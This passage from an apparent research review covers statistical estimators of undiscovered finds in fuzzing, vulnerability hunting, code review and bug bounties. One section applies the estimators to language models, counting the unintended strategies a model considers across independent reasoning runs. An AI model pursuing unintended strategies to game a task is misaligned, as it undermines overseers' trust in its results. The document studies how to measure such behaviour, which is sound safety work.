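*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) gave the first probabilistic analysis of this bias and proposed two kinds of corrected estimator. Reset counts singletons only since the fuzzer last saved an input. Mean Local makes a separate estimate for each saved input and averages these estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input.

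A third approach removes the order in which the finds arrived. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024), Liyanage, Lee and colleagues shuffled the records within stretches of a greybox campaign so that each stretch resembled a search with fixed probabilities. They estimated the coverage rate (new pieces of code reached per unit of effort) from many such stretches. On a log-log plot against effort, the estimates fell roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extended to make forecasts. They tested the forecasts on 30 week-long campaigns for each of five programs, looking ahead by up to three times the length of the campaign so far. For four of the five programs, the error was at most a tenth that of a standard method from ecology.

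A straight line on those axes fits both logarithmic growth, where the rate falls as 1/t, and a power law, where it falls more slowly. The method cannot predict a change in slope, such as a sudden jump or a late levelling-off.

### Finds that arrive together

Even with fixed probabilities, counting singletons can mislead when one input reveals many species at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program that has four singletons after 99 inputs. The hundredth input reaches a rarely visited part of the code and runs about 1,000 new pieces of it. Dividing singletons by inputs now gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

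Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton, rather than the singletons themselves. In the example, only 3 of the 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. Ma and Chao had devised this method with Chinese poetry in mind, where one line may contain several characters that appear nowhere else in the sample. Lee and Böhme also found a way to update the count during fuzzing without storing a full record of every input, and presented the work at ICSE in April 2026.

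The test of the new estimator used 20 runs on each of eight widely used programs, with the fuzzer's coverage guidance switched off. It compared the estimate at each point in the first 24 hours with how often an equal number of further inputs reached new code. The new estimator's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. After 24 hours, one run on the font library FreeType had 425 singletons, but they came from only 59 inputs. Of an equal number of further inputs in that run, 58 reached new code. The two methods were almost equally accurate for the image library libpng, where a single input less often makes several finds at once.

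The difference can determine when a tester stops. On the database program SQLite, the true discovery probability fell to 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes on average. The new estimator's estimate fell to that level after 7 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate did so after almost 6 hours.

Results for actual bugs were weaker. In four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the new estimator's error was between 3 and 20 times smaller than Good-Turing's, but its estimates of residual risk were still roughly 40 to 350 times too high on average. The overestimation is partly unavoidable because most new code contains no bug.

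Lee and Böhme also switched coverage guidance back on and tested the 2021 estimators. Reset underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of about 2,600 on average, which could lead a tester to stop much too early. Mean Local overestimated it by a factor of about 70, and a version that counted inputs instead of singletons overestimated it by a factor of about 33. Even the better corrections give only a rough estimate for an adaptive search.

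### False peaks

Estimates of the total have similar problems. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven estimators, including relatives of Chao1, on six real programs. They fuzzed each program 30 times, for a week each time, and counted the basic blocks (short stretches of code without branches) that the fuzzer reached. The table compares the totals estimated after one day with the number of blocks reached by the end of the week.

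| Program | Blocks reached after a day | Range of the seven estimates | Blocks reached after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362–17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439–7,068 | 7,204 |
| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004–4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782–3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, the fuzzer exceeded every estimate within the week. The researchers call these estimates false peaks, after the points on a climb that look like the summit until higher ground comes into view. For gif2png and jsoncpp, all seven estimators wrongly indicated after a day that nothing was left to find.

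Adaptive bias cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimators also performed poorly in simulated searches without it. The researchers ran these simulations by drawing repeatedly from the frequencies recorded in the week-long campaigns, so the probabilities were fixed and the total was known. The estimators gave almost no information about the total until the search was within about a factor of ten of the effort needed to reach it. After that, they were accurate to within 3%. An estimator of this kind can therefore confirm that a search is close to saturation but cannot predict saturation long before it happens.

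It is still uncertain how much of the error comes from adaptive bias. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) published a plan for testing this, *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, before collecting their results. They will run the same fuzzer with and without coverage guidance and check whether the two estimates agree once singletons no longer outnumber doubletons, which is when the estimates become trustworthy under a proposed rule. They will also use artificial programs with a known amount of reachable code.

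### Estimating what language models have not yet said

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, though to facts and words rather than strategies. *Forking* uses Good-Turing to estimate how often new text will continue a context from the training data with a token that never followed it there.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many mathematical theorems models can name. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for 20 theorems, checked the answers against sources such as Wikipedia, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then used the smoothed extrapolation above to estimate how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many questions. ChatGPT-3.5 had named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o, 868 to 702, but ChatGPT-4o had the higher estimated total, 1,189 to 1,064. ChatGPT-3.5 had more theorems at every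 frequency of appearance, but ChatGPT-4o's counts fell more steeply as frequency rose. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that ChatGPT-4o produces more rare theorems.

Li and colleagues tested the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the true counts for up to three times the observed effort, the range they could check. However, the published totals extrapolate by a factor of 100, while the theoretical limit for 600,000 answers is a factor of about 13. The answers were also not independent, since a model listing 20 theorems will usually avoid repeating itself within the list.

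Li and colleagues chose the factor of 100 because the forecasts levelled off at around 80. But the smoothed formula levels off whatever the data are, so the levelling-off is not evidence that a model's knowledge is running out. As t grows, the weight on singletons approaches k, the number of trials in the smoothing, and the weight on doubletons approaches −k(k − 1)/2. With k at 8, the forecast settles near 8 times the singletons, minus 28 times the doubletons, plus similar fixed multiples of the later counts.

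The totals also depended on the questions, since clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. As with fuzzing, the estimate covers only what this search method can find.

### What to count in a model's reasoning

A single long chain of thought is a poor sample for these methods because each step builds on the last. Separate runs with the same prompt, model and effort setting are much better, because they are independent and each strategy has a fixed chance of appearing in any one of them. An investigator would list the distinct unintended strategies that the model considered or tried in each run, then count how many strategies appear in exactly one run and how many in exactly two.

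Suppose 200 runs contain 12 unintended strategies. Five of them appear in only one run each, and those five are spread over four runs. Two others appear in two runs each. By Lee and Böhme's method, the chance that the next run contains a new strategy is about 4 in 200, or 2%. By Chao's formula, there are at least 12 + 5²/(2 × 2), or about 18, strategies in total. If the 200 runs had contained no unintended strategies, the chance that a run contains one could still be as high as 1.5%.

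These figures can be used to forecast what more runs of the same length would find, but not what longer runs would find, because additional reasoning can change the probabilities, much as a saved input does for a fuzzer. To compare estimates across effort settings, an investigator would need a fresh set of runs at each setting.

The counts also depend on recognising when two strategies are the same. Recording one strategy under two names can create false singletons, and Chao's formula squares the number of singletons. If such errors raised the number of singletons from five to ten and the number of recorded strategies from 12 to 17, the estimated total would rise from 18 to 42. Ecologists have the same difficulty. In a study Böhme cites, experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time.

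## How many more bugs does more fuzzing find?

The most direct way to learn the shape of a discovery curve is to keep fuzzing the same programs and count the discoveries. Böhme and Falk (2020) did this in *Fuzzing* with almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. In most of their tests, the number of discoveries grew logarithmically, and in most of the others it grew even more slowly.

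### The experiments

Böhme and Falk used two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and Google's LibFuzzer, on three sets of programs.

| Programs | Fuzzer | Length of each run | Runs per program | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 263 from OSS-Fuzz | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 4 | Runs that crashed; code reached |
| 25 from Google's Fuzzer Test Suite | LibFuzzer | 6 hours | 20 | Known vulnerabilities found; code reached |
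| 6 other programs | AFL | 4 days (90 days for libxml2) | 10 | Inputs saved for reaching something new; code reached |

LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so no run could find more than one bug. The bug counts therefore show how much the difficulty of finding a bug varies between programs. Only the coverage counts show how discoveries accumulate within one program.

The choice of programs favoured curves that keep rising. Böhme and Falk left out OSS-Fuzz programs that crashed or saturated within the first few minutes. Many of the remaining programs came with seed inputs, the example files a fuzzer starts from. With these seeds, LibFuzzer often stopped reaching new code soon after the start, so the researchers removed the seeds. The same program can therefore look saturated or productive depending on the inputs the fuzzer starts with.

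Böhme and Falk express effort in machines, but they did not add machines in these experiments. They converted running time into machines, counting a discovery after 32 minutes on one machine as a discovery after one minute on 32 machines. The experiments therefore measured the effect of running longer. The results apply to adding machines only if every machine can use the others' discoveries immediately and without overhead.

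### Each new find costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk fuzzed the OSS-Fuzz programs on one to eight machines, running each machine for 45 minutes. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of crashes and amount of new coverage. A straight line fitted against the logarithm of effort explained more than 98% of the variation. This is weaker evidence of logarithmic growth than it seems, because over only three doublings, a straight line would also explain about 98% of the variation if growth followed the square root of effort.

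The Test Suite gives better evidence, since its one-minute runs cover eight doublings in the number of machines. In those runs, 256 machines found about eight more vulnerabilities than one machine did, or roughly one more per doubling. The straight line explained 98.6% of the variation, while square-root growth would have explained about 89%.

Böhme and Falk derived their first empirical law from these results. Exponentially more machines find at most linearly more bugs in a fixed time.

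The six programs fuzzed with AFL were less regular. For three, the number of saved inputs followed a straight line on the logarithmic axis, and for the other three it rose more slowly. For the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Coverage of the XML library libxml2, however, jumped unexpectedly. Böhme and Falk kept fuzzing it for three months, the equivalent of 2,880 machines for 45 minutes. They found two phases of growth, each a straight line on the logarithmic axis, and a forecast from the first phase alone would have been too low.

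To illustrate the law, Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines and then finds five more by using 100 times as many. They put the chance that an attacker with twice that many machines finds another bug at about 15% or less. This figure is a mistake, because it equals 1/log₂ 100 and so leaves out the factor of five. The expected number of finds per doubling is 5/log₂ 100, or about 0.75, which makes the chance of at least one about 53% if finds are independent. At this rate, each further bug takes about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before.

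Diminishing returns also affect where testers should direct their effort. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that fuzzing many programs a little takes much less effort per bug than fuzzing one program deeply. In the earlier example of 1,000 bugs spread over 32 doublings, a tester who had already run a million inputs would find 31 more bugs by running a second million on the same program, but about 650 by running them on a similar, untested program.

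### The chance of finding one particular bug

The logarithmic law describes the total number of bugs found. For a single bug, extra effort helps much more at first. If one machine misses the bug with probability q in the available time, m machines all miss it with probability q^m, so the chance of finding it is 1 − q^m.

If one machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a particular bug, ten machines have a chance of about 1 in 100, and 100 machines have about 9.5%. The chance reaches 63% at 1,000 machines and almost 100% at 10,000. It rises nearly in proportion to effort until discovery becomes likely, then levels off toward 100%. On a logarithmic effort axis, the curve is S-shaped and steepest at 63%. This relationship is Böhme and Falk's third law. They describe the early rise as exponential because their axis doubles the number of machines at each step.

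They compared this pattern with the known vulnerabilities in the Test Suite by measuring how many of the 20 runs found each one within 20 seconds of rescaled time. Every run on a single machine found the vulnerability in the network library c-ares. No run found those in two other libraries, harfbuzz and lcms. For many of the others, the number of successful runs rose along an S-shaped curve as machines were added, and these curves were centred on very different numbers of machines.

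Böhme and Falk's second law is that the time needed to repeat a given set of finds is inversely proportional to the number of machines. In their OSS-Fuzz data, 512 machines cut the time for 166 runs to crash from 5 hours 55 minutes to under a minute. But dividing every time by 512 would give this result whatever the fuzzer did. The second law therefore follows from assuming perfect sharing, and the experiments could not have contradicted it.

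### How S-shaped curves add up to a straight line

The first and third laws are consistent. Doubling the effort can nearly double the chance of finding a hard bug yet add only a fixed number of bugs to the total, because at any level of effort most bugs are either almost certain to be found or almost certain to be missed. A single bug's chance of being found rises from 10% to 90% as effort grows by a factor of about 22, or between four and five doublings, which is a small part of a range that covers dozens of doublings. If the rises for different bugs are evenly spaced across that range, about the same number of bugs are partway through their rise at any point, and the total grows in a straight line when plotted against the number of doublings.

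Böhme and Falk illustrated this with a simulation of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 species. They spread the species' difficulties randomly and evenly across a range of 32 doublings, which gives logarithmic growth in the mixture formula. They then increased the number of machines from one to about a million. One species gave a single S-shaped curve, ten gave an irregular staircase, and 1,000 gave an almost perfectly straight line, with about 31 more species found per doubling of machines.

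With ten species to find, a search finds one new species on average for every ninefold increase in effort, but the gaps vary widely. A given 32-fold increase within the range has an 18% chance of finding nothing. This matters for any search with few things to find. If a task contains only a handful of unintended strategies, a long stretch without a new one would be weak evidence that a model had found them all.

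Böhme and Falk call their distribution of probabilities a power law, although the discovery curve it produces is logarithmic. They infer from their straight lines that real vulnerabilities roughly follow this distribution. The simulation can't confirm that, because it assumes the distribution. Separate measurements of bug rates, such as the roughly geometric sequences in Nagel's experiments for NASA, are better evidence. The probability analysis also covers only blackbox fuzzers, whose chance of hitting each bug stays constant, while the experiments used fuzzers that learn from what they find.

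### Other formulas for the same curves

Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014) derives the mixture formula for fuzzing and then simplifies it to a few groups, each made up of equally difficult bugs. This gives a sum of Goel-Okumoto curves, one for each group. A single group described real fuzzing curves reasonably well, and three groups fitted the data available to Microsoft almost perfectly.

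Each of these curves levels off, but their good fit doesn't show that real searches do. The curve for one group of bugs makes most of its rise while effort grows by a factor of about 20, so three groups together can produce a curve that looks logarithmic over several orders of magnitude. Microsoft also warns that, as with estimates of the number of species, the early data can miss a large group of very rare bugs. In an older Microsoft experiment cited in the same post, one fuzzer's curve had not flattened after 27 million inputs.

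Bug counts within single programs can suggest faster growth than Böhme and Falk's law predicts. In blackbox fuzzing of several Linux programs, 363 distinct bugs caused about 4,000 crashes, and a few of the bugs caused a large share of them. In a simple model of such data, the probability of triggering the i-th most common bug is proportional to 1/i^α, so the number of distinct bugs found after t inputs grows as t^(1/α). The fitted α was 2.21 for the video program ffmpeg and 3.53 for the image program jpegtran. Each doubling of the number of inputs would then add about 37% to the total for ffmpeg and 22% for jpegtran, whereas under logarithmic growth the percentage would shrink with each doubling.

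A formula that fits the curve better may not help forecast where the curve ends. *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) compared six families of distributions for coverage discovery. The families that fit the observed discoveries better did not give better estimates of all the code a fuzzer could reach.

### Longer runs and changing programs

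In the largest later test of logarithmic growth, Liyanage and colleagues plotted coverage from week-long runs of 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which together took more than a century of processor time. For 22 programs, average coverage followed a straight line from the start when plotted against the logarithm of time, and for seven more it did so after the first hour. Only one program, jsoncpp, showed a visible ceiling.

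This supports Böhme and Falk's law for coverage, but a fuzzer can reach code without finding the bug in it. *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (Böhme, 2022) tested ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found a very strong correlation between a fuzzer's coverage and the number of bugs it found. Coverage is therefore a reasonable substitute for bug counts when bugs are too rare to count, though a correlation between fuzzers doesn't establish that the coverage and bug curves have the same shape.

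For some programs, discovery speeds up even on a logarithmic axis. *UniFuzz* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the UltraFuzz paper, reports the average number of paths AFL found in the font library FreeType on a single processor core.

| Hours of fuzzing | Paths found | New paths in the latest doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,538 | – |
| 8 | 2,786 | 248 |
| 16 | 3,270 | 484 |
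| 32 | 4,173 | 903 |
| 64 | 6,257 | 2,084 |
| 128 | 8,044 | 1,787 |

Under the first law, the last column should stay constant or fall, but it rose more than eightfold before dipping slightly. These are averages of only three runs, and other programs in the same experiments levelled off. Still, the averages show that a coverage-guided search can reach a part of a program with more to find after days of slow progress, as it did with libxml2.

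In projects that have been fuzzed for years, saturation can be hard to distinguish from logarithmic growth. Liyanage and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz reports five months apart and found that 72% of the projects had not reached a single additional function, while the median gain among the rest was just over 2%. They concluded that the fuzzers' collections of inputs were saturated. But for a project that has already had three years of constant fuzzing, five more months is less than a fifth of a doubling, so logarithmic growth would look similar.

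In practice, the programs also change. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* examined about 1.12 million short OSS-Fuzz sessions on 878 projects. Fuzzers found a bug in 36% of projects in the first session and in 20% in the second. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session and then stayed around 2.19% for more than 2,000 sessions. If the share had kept falling as 1/t from 36%, it would have been about 1.4% by the 26th session and 0.04% by the thousandth.

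New code is a likely reason that the rate stopped falling so quickly. The paper cites an earlier finding that recent code changes introduced 77% of the bugs found by fuzzing. The discovery rate can therefore stay nearly constant because developers keep adding bugs, even if fuzzing each version gives diminishing returns.

The rate of bug discovery in these projects is also uneven. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) plotted cumulative counts for projects with more than 200 bugs and found bursts of rapid discovery between slow periods. This is partly because Google's system gives more machines to targets where fuzzing is currently reaching new code, which makes the curve steeper during bursts and flatter during slow periods.

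### Searching together or apart

Böhme and Falk also ran a small experiment with fuzzers that actually ran in parallel, to test how much their assumption of perfect sharing mattered. They compared up to 32 blackbox fuzzers with equal numbers of coverage-guided fuzzers that either kept separate saved inputs or shared a common pool. Without sharing, the coverage-guided fuzzers scaled little better than the blackbox ones. Coverage still grew logarithmically, but each doubling of machines added much less new coverage.

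Coverage-guided fuzzers gain their advantage by building on earlier finds, so separate fuzzers must each repeat the early steps before they can go deeper. Separate runs of an AI model may waste effort in the same way if they don't share findings, so the curve for more runs could be much flatter than the curve for one longer run.

Parallel fuzzers can duplicate work even when they share inputs. In AFL's standard parallel mode, the fuzzers regularly copy each other's useful inputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Facilitating Parallel Fuzzing with Mutually-exclusive Task Distribution*, tracked two such fuzzers on four programs. After six hours, the fuzzers had worked on more than 42% of the saved inputs repeatedly and had never worked on nearly 20%. The researchers then built a version that gives each fuzzer different inputs, which removed more than half of the overlap and raised coverage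 by about 10% in a 24-hour test on nine programs.

Coordinated fuzzers running in parallel can find more than a single fuzzer given the same total computing time. Zhou and colleagues' system found on average 9% more paths than a single AFL fuzzer when each had 4 core-hours, and 28% more when each had 128. They attribute this to the way AFL doubles the effort it spends on an input when that input leads to a new path. If two fuzzers working on different inputs find the same path at the same time, both inputs get the extra effort, whereas a single fuzzer would give it only to the first.

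Zhou and colleagues suggest that this result might threaten Böhme and Falk's law. It undermines the assumption that one long run with perfect sharing is the best case, but the returns still diminish. Across their 12 programs, the coordinated system found only 1.3 to 4.6 times as many paths with 32 times as much computing.

### What a better fuzzer changes

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what the laws meant in practice, several replied that testers should improve their fuzzers rather than buy more machines. Cornelius Aschermann pointed out that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, because better feedback or better ways of altering inputs can make the bug orders of magnitude easier to find.

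Böhme gave an example in a talk for Never Work in Theory. A program checks four characters one after another and crashes only if they spell "bad!". A blackbox fuzzer that picks each character at random needs about 4.3 billion inputs on average. A coverage-guided fuzzer starts with a random input and changes one character at a time. Each change has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right position and character, and the fuzzer saves any input that gets the program one check further. Later steps take longer because the fuzzer also spends time on older saved inputs, but it needs about 10,000 inputs in total. A version that concentrates on the rarest saved input needs about 4,000.

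The same arithmetic gives the cost of bugs that lie behind fewer checks.

| Correct characters needed | Blackbox | Coverage-guided | Coverage-guided, better choice of input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| 3 | 16.8 million | 6,144 | 3,072 |
| 4 | 4.3 billion | 10,240 | 4,096 |

Coverage feedback lets a fuzzer find more bugs per doubling of effort. The blackbox fuzzer needs 24 doublings to get from the first bug to the fourth, while the coverage-guided fuzzer needs a little over three. A blackbox fuzzer that ran ten times faster would find each of these bugs ten times sooner, but it would still need 24 doublings to get from the first to the fourth.

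This advantage depends on the program revealing partial progress. If the program compared all four characters in a single step, coverage would not show that the first three were right. Real programs contain both kinds of check, which may be why AFL and LibFuzzer still showed roughly logarithmic growth despite their feedback. Hamelin, in *Preprint survey*, expects smarter fuzzers only to postpone the problem, because once they have found nearly everything they can, the next bug again takes a great deal of effort.

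Böhme and Falk recommend comparing fuzzers by how long each takes to make the same finds, because on a logarithmic curve a small lead in bugs or coverage can represent a large saving in effort. If each doubling of machines yields 0.75 more bugs, for example, a fuzzer that is three bugs behind would need 16 times as many machines to catch up.

A different fuzzer can also find bugs that the first would almost never reach. According to Microsoft's post, a new five-line fuzzer sometimes finds many bugs in a product that a sophisticated fuzzer has already tested with millions of inputs. The post concludes that a bug's chance of being found depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, and that running 12 different fuzzers for a month should find more good bugs than running one for a year. These conclusions are inferences from experience, without a controlled comparison.

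## What happens when the searchers are people?

People have to learn a system before they can attack it, they know different techniques, and they stop when the search no longer seems worth their time. All three factors change the shape of the discovery curve, but few studies recorded how long anyone worked, and most of those were small experiments. Bug bounties have produced far more finds, but with no record of the hours worked.

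### Measuring the effort behind a break-in

Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993), in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, proposed measuring a system's security by its chance of surviving a given amount of attacking effort, rather than a given length of time, without a breach. They counted the attacker's education, skill and experience as effort, along with hours and money, and hoped experiments would show how to combine these into one number.

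For a pilot experiment, the researchers wanted about 10 to 15 attackers of similar skill, and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The target was a network of 22 workstations that other people were using normally. The students had ordinary user accounts, and the researchers planted no flaws. They also pointed out that attackers can gain something before any breach by gradually learning about the system, progress that a count of breaches misses.

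Based on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system, *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1996) proposes that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare and mostly due to luck. In the standard attack phase, they are much more likely. In the innovative phase, when attackers presumably have to invent their own methods, breaches become rare again.

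These phases would give an S-shaped curve even if discoveries were plotted against effort, because searchers' chance of a breach rises at first as they learn.

Within the standard phase, the times between breaches seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which is what a constant breach rate produces. The 1997 version of the work, *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, drew the same conclusion. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005) write in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* that Jonsson's experiments suggest a pair of non-professional attackers needs about 4 hours per breach, although it is unclear whether that means 4 hours for the pair or for each person. If the rate is constant and the average wait is 4 hours, a pair has a 14% chance of going 8 hours without a breach. The expected wait after those 8 hours is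 still 4 hours, so a gap that long doesn't indicate that the breaches are running out.

The evidence for a constant rate is modest. Jonsson's doctoral thesis, *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* (1996), draws on two experiments and concludes only that an exponential distribution is "not improbable" in the standard phase. A slowly falling rate might have passed the same test. Looking only at the standard phase also leaves out the start and end of the attack, where the rate is supposed to change. Most of the recorded attacks belonged to the standard phase, so the experiments tell us much less about the innovative phase, where the curve should flatten.

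McQueen and colleagues modelled how long different kinds of attack take. They assumed that an attacker with a working exploit for one of a component's known flaws needs one working day. If the flaw is known but the attacker must find or write the exploit, each attempt takes 5.8 days on average. If the attacker has to wait for or discover a new flaw, their formula gives about 21 days for an expert and 193 for a novice. These figures are rough. For example, the differences between skill levels come from an expert's judgement of 20 vulnerabilities.

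One study modeled how long an attacker would take to compromise an industrial control system before and after security improvements that removed 86% of its vulnerabilities. The easiest route into the system went through a component that had lost only 42% of its vulnerabilities, and the estimated time to compromise that component rose by 13% to 30%. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so removing many flaws may not delay the first find by much.

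Rates from one penetration test are also a poor guide to the next. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022) describes an earlier test by Austin and colleagues in which six people spent a combined 30 hours on OpenEMR, a medical-records system, and found eight vulnerabilities, or 1.33 per person. In the 2022 study, students tested a similar system, OpenMRS, and found 185 distinct vulnerabilities, or 2.94 per student, which implies about 63 students. The larger group found more per person, even though adding people usually leads to more duplicates and fewer distinct finds per person. The systems and the testers differed, so this doesn't show that larger groups are more productive. The choice of system alone can change the count greatly, as when automated tools that attack a running application found 710 vulnerabilities in OpenEMR and 22 in Tolven.

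### How much reviewers overlap

Reading code is another way to search for vulnerabilities, and reviewers are easy to compare because they can all read the same code. In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how willing they were to report a flaw. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) cites the experiment to support the point that finding a vulnerability can take several reviewers, which makes manual review expensive.

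In a later experiment, *Less is More* (2022), 37% of participants found one planted vulnerability and 53% found another. If reviewers work independently, there is a 96% chance that at least one of seven would catch the harder flaw, and a 95% chance that at least one of four would catch the easier one.

A figure like 37% can mean two things. Perhaps every reviewer has a 37% chance of noticing the flaw on each reading. One person who reads the code seven times would then have a 96% chance of finding it, the same as seven people who each read it once. Or perhaps 37% of reviewers know this kind of flaw and always spot it, while the others never do. Seven people would still have a 96% chance, but one person would have a 37% chance however often they read the code. A single round of reviews can't distinguish these cases, although they have opposite implications for whether to extend one search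 or start another.

Real reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* describes an experiment by Braz and colleagues in which several developers missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect. When told that the code contained a vulnerability, many of them could identify it. They had the knowledge but hadn't been looking for security problems. A person's chance of finding a flaw therefore depends partly on where their attention is, which an instruction can change. People also stop early, so *Less is More* checks whether its results would hold if some participants had missed the second flaw only because they stopped after finding the first.

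The overlap between two reviewers' findings provides an estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, so a reasonable guess is that the second reviewer's 10 flaws are half of all the flaws, for a total of 20. Together the reviewers found 16, so about 4 remain.

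This method assumes that the two reviewers find flaws independently. If some flaws are easy for everyone, the reviewers will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low, as with Chao's estimator. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of flaw, they will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. With only 2 flaws in common instead of 6, for example, the estimated total would be 60.

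Overlap also matters to governments that keep vulnerabilities secret for their own use. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) explains that some people see little point in secrecy if a government's adversaries hold the same vulnerabilities, but that a small overlap might justify it.

### Searching many programs or one

*The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Marrero and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a team does better by studying one or two programs closely or by trying many briefly. The researchers divided 12 volunteers from US Cyber Command into two teams of six with similar experience. Both teams spent four working days on each strategy, but in opposite orders.

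All the targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. For the deep search, the teams searched two programs that accept network connections by default. For the broad search, they could choose from about 1,000 others, and their leaders encouraged them to give up quickly and pick targets they could finish in two hours. Both searches mainly produced fuzzing harnesses, small pieces of code that feed a fuzzer's inputs to part of a program. The researchers later ran every harness three times for 24 hours and counted the distinct bugs in each run.

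| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs in each of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, deep (first week) | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, broad (second week) | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, broad (first week) | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| Team B, deep (second week) | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

On average, the broad searches found about 11 times as many bugs as the deep ones. They produced about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found roughly twice as many bugs. Only the broad searches found bugs that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which are often serious. Because so few people took part, the difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance only when they combined both teams' results.

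The comparison was unequal by design, since 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two, and the two were harder than average to analyse. Nosco and colleagues accept this and argue that it is why a broad search is better. Their experiment is good evidence about how to choose targets, and it is consistent with the earlier argument for fuzzing many programs a little each. It doesn't show how the number of bugs found in one program grows with effort.

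People did run out of useful things to do in the deep searches. Less experienced members found valuable information online at the start, then contributed much less for the rest of the week. Neither team found any bugs in one of the two programs. Participants also reported more frustration and doubt during these searches.

Four days may be too short for a deep search to succeed, especially if learning the program takes much of that time. Nosco and colleagues themselves mention a successful deep search in which Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, used tools it had built for the purpose to find 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year. Nosco and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with less experienced people trying many programs first and experts then studying the ones that were too hard for them.

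### Crowds of bounty hunters

Maillart and colleagues studied much larger groups, using the rewards that 35 public bug bounty programmes had paid through HackerOne by February 2016. They found that the number of bugs discovered rose slightly faster than the number of researchers, h, in proportion to h^1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers found 2.14 times as many bugs, and one with ten times as many researchers found 12.6 times as many.

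Individual researchers seldom found many bugs in the same programme. The frequency of a researcher's k-th find in one programme fell as k^−1.85, so for every 1,000 researchers with a first find, about 280 would make a second and 14 a tenth. When Maillart and colleagues counted each researcher's finds across all programmes, the frequency fell as k^−1.05, so about 480 would make a second find and 90 a tenth.

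A crowd can keep finding bugs even if each member soon stops. If every researcher finds three bugs and then stops, 100 researchers will find 300 bugs and 1,000 will find 3,000, provided no two find the same bug. If they all find the same three, the total stays at three no matter how many people join. The total therefore grows nearly in proportion to the number of researchers only when they find mostly different bugs.

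Maillart and colleagues explain this with the theory of Brady and his co-authors, in which bugs survive testing until a change of environment exposes them. Each researcher chooses inputs according to their own skills and habits, and so tests the program in a slightly different environment. In the mixture formula, each person has their own set of rates, and someone who has found all the bugs that have high rates for them will have much more trouble finding the next one.

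Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement each other and are not simply interchangeable. They criticise Uber for designing its 2016 programme partly to identify and hire the best researchers, since this might discourage everyone else. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting newcomers instead of trying harder to keep those who have already done well.

The data support this explanation less firmly than the exponents suggest. The h^1.10 result compares different programmes, so it doesn't show what would happen if one programme doubled its number of researchers. A popular website with many flaws will attract more researchers and also yield more bugs. The data also consist of rewards, so they probably leave out people who found nothing or whose bug had already been reported. If newcomers to a crowded programme increasingly earned nothing, the exponent might not reflect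 it.

The k^−1.85 result also does not establish that individual researchers find bugs at a declining rate. Maillart and colleagues start from a model in which each further find is less likely by a constant factor, which would give an exponential decline, but they observed a power law. Under that power law, only 28% of researchers with one find go on to a second, but 84% of those with ten go on to an eleventh. The most likely reason is that people who reach ten finds are more skilled or more persistent than most. Even if every researcher found bugs at a constant rate for as long as they stayed, differences in how long they stayed could produce the same decline. Separating these explanations would require data on the hours each researcher worked between finds, which Maillart and colleagues did not have.

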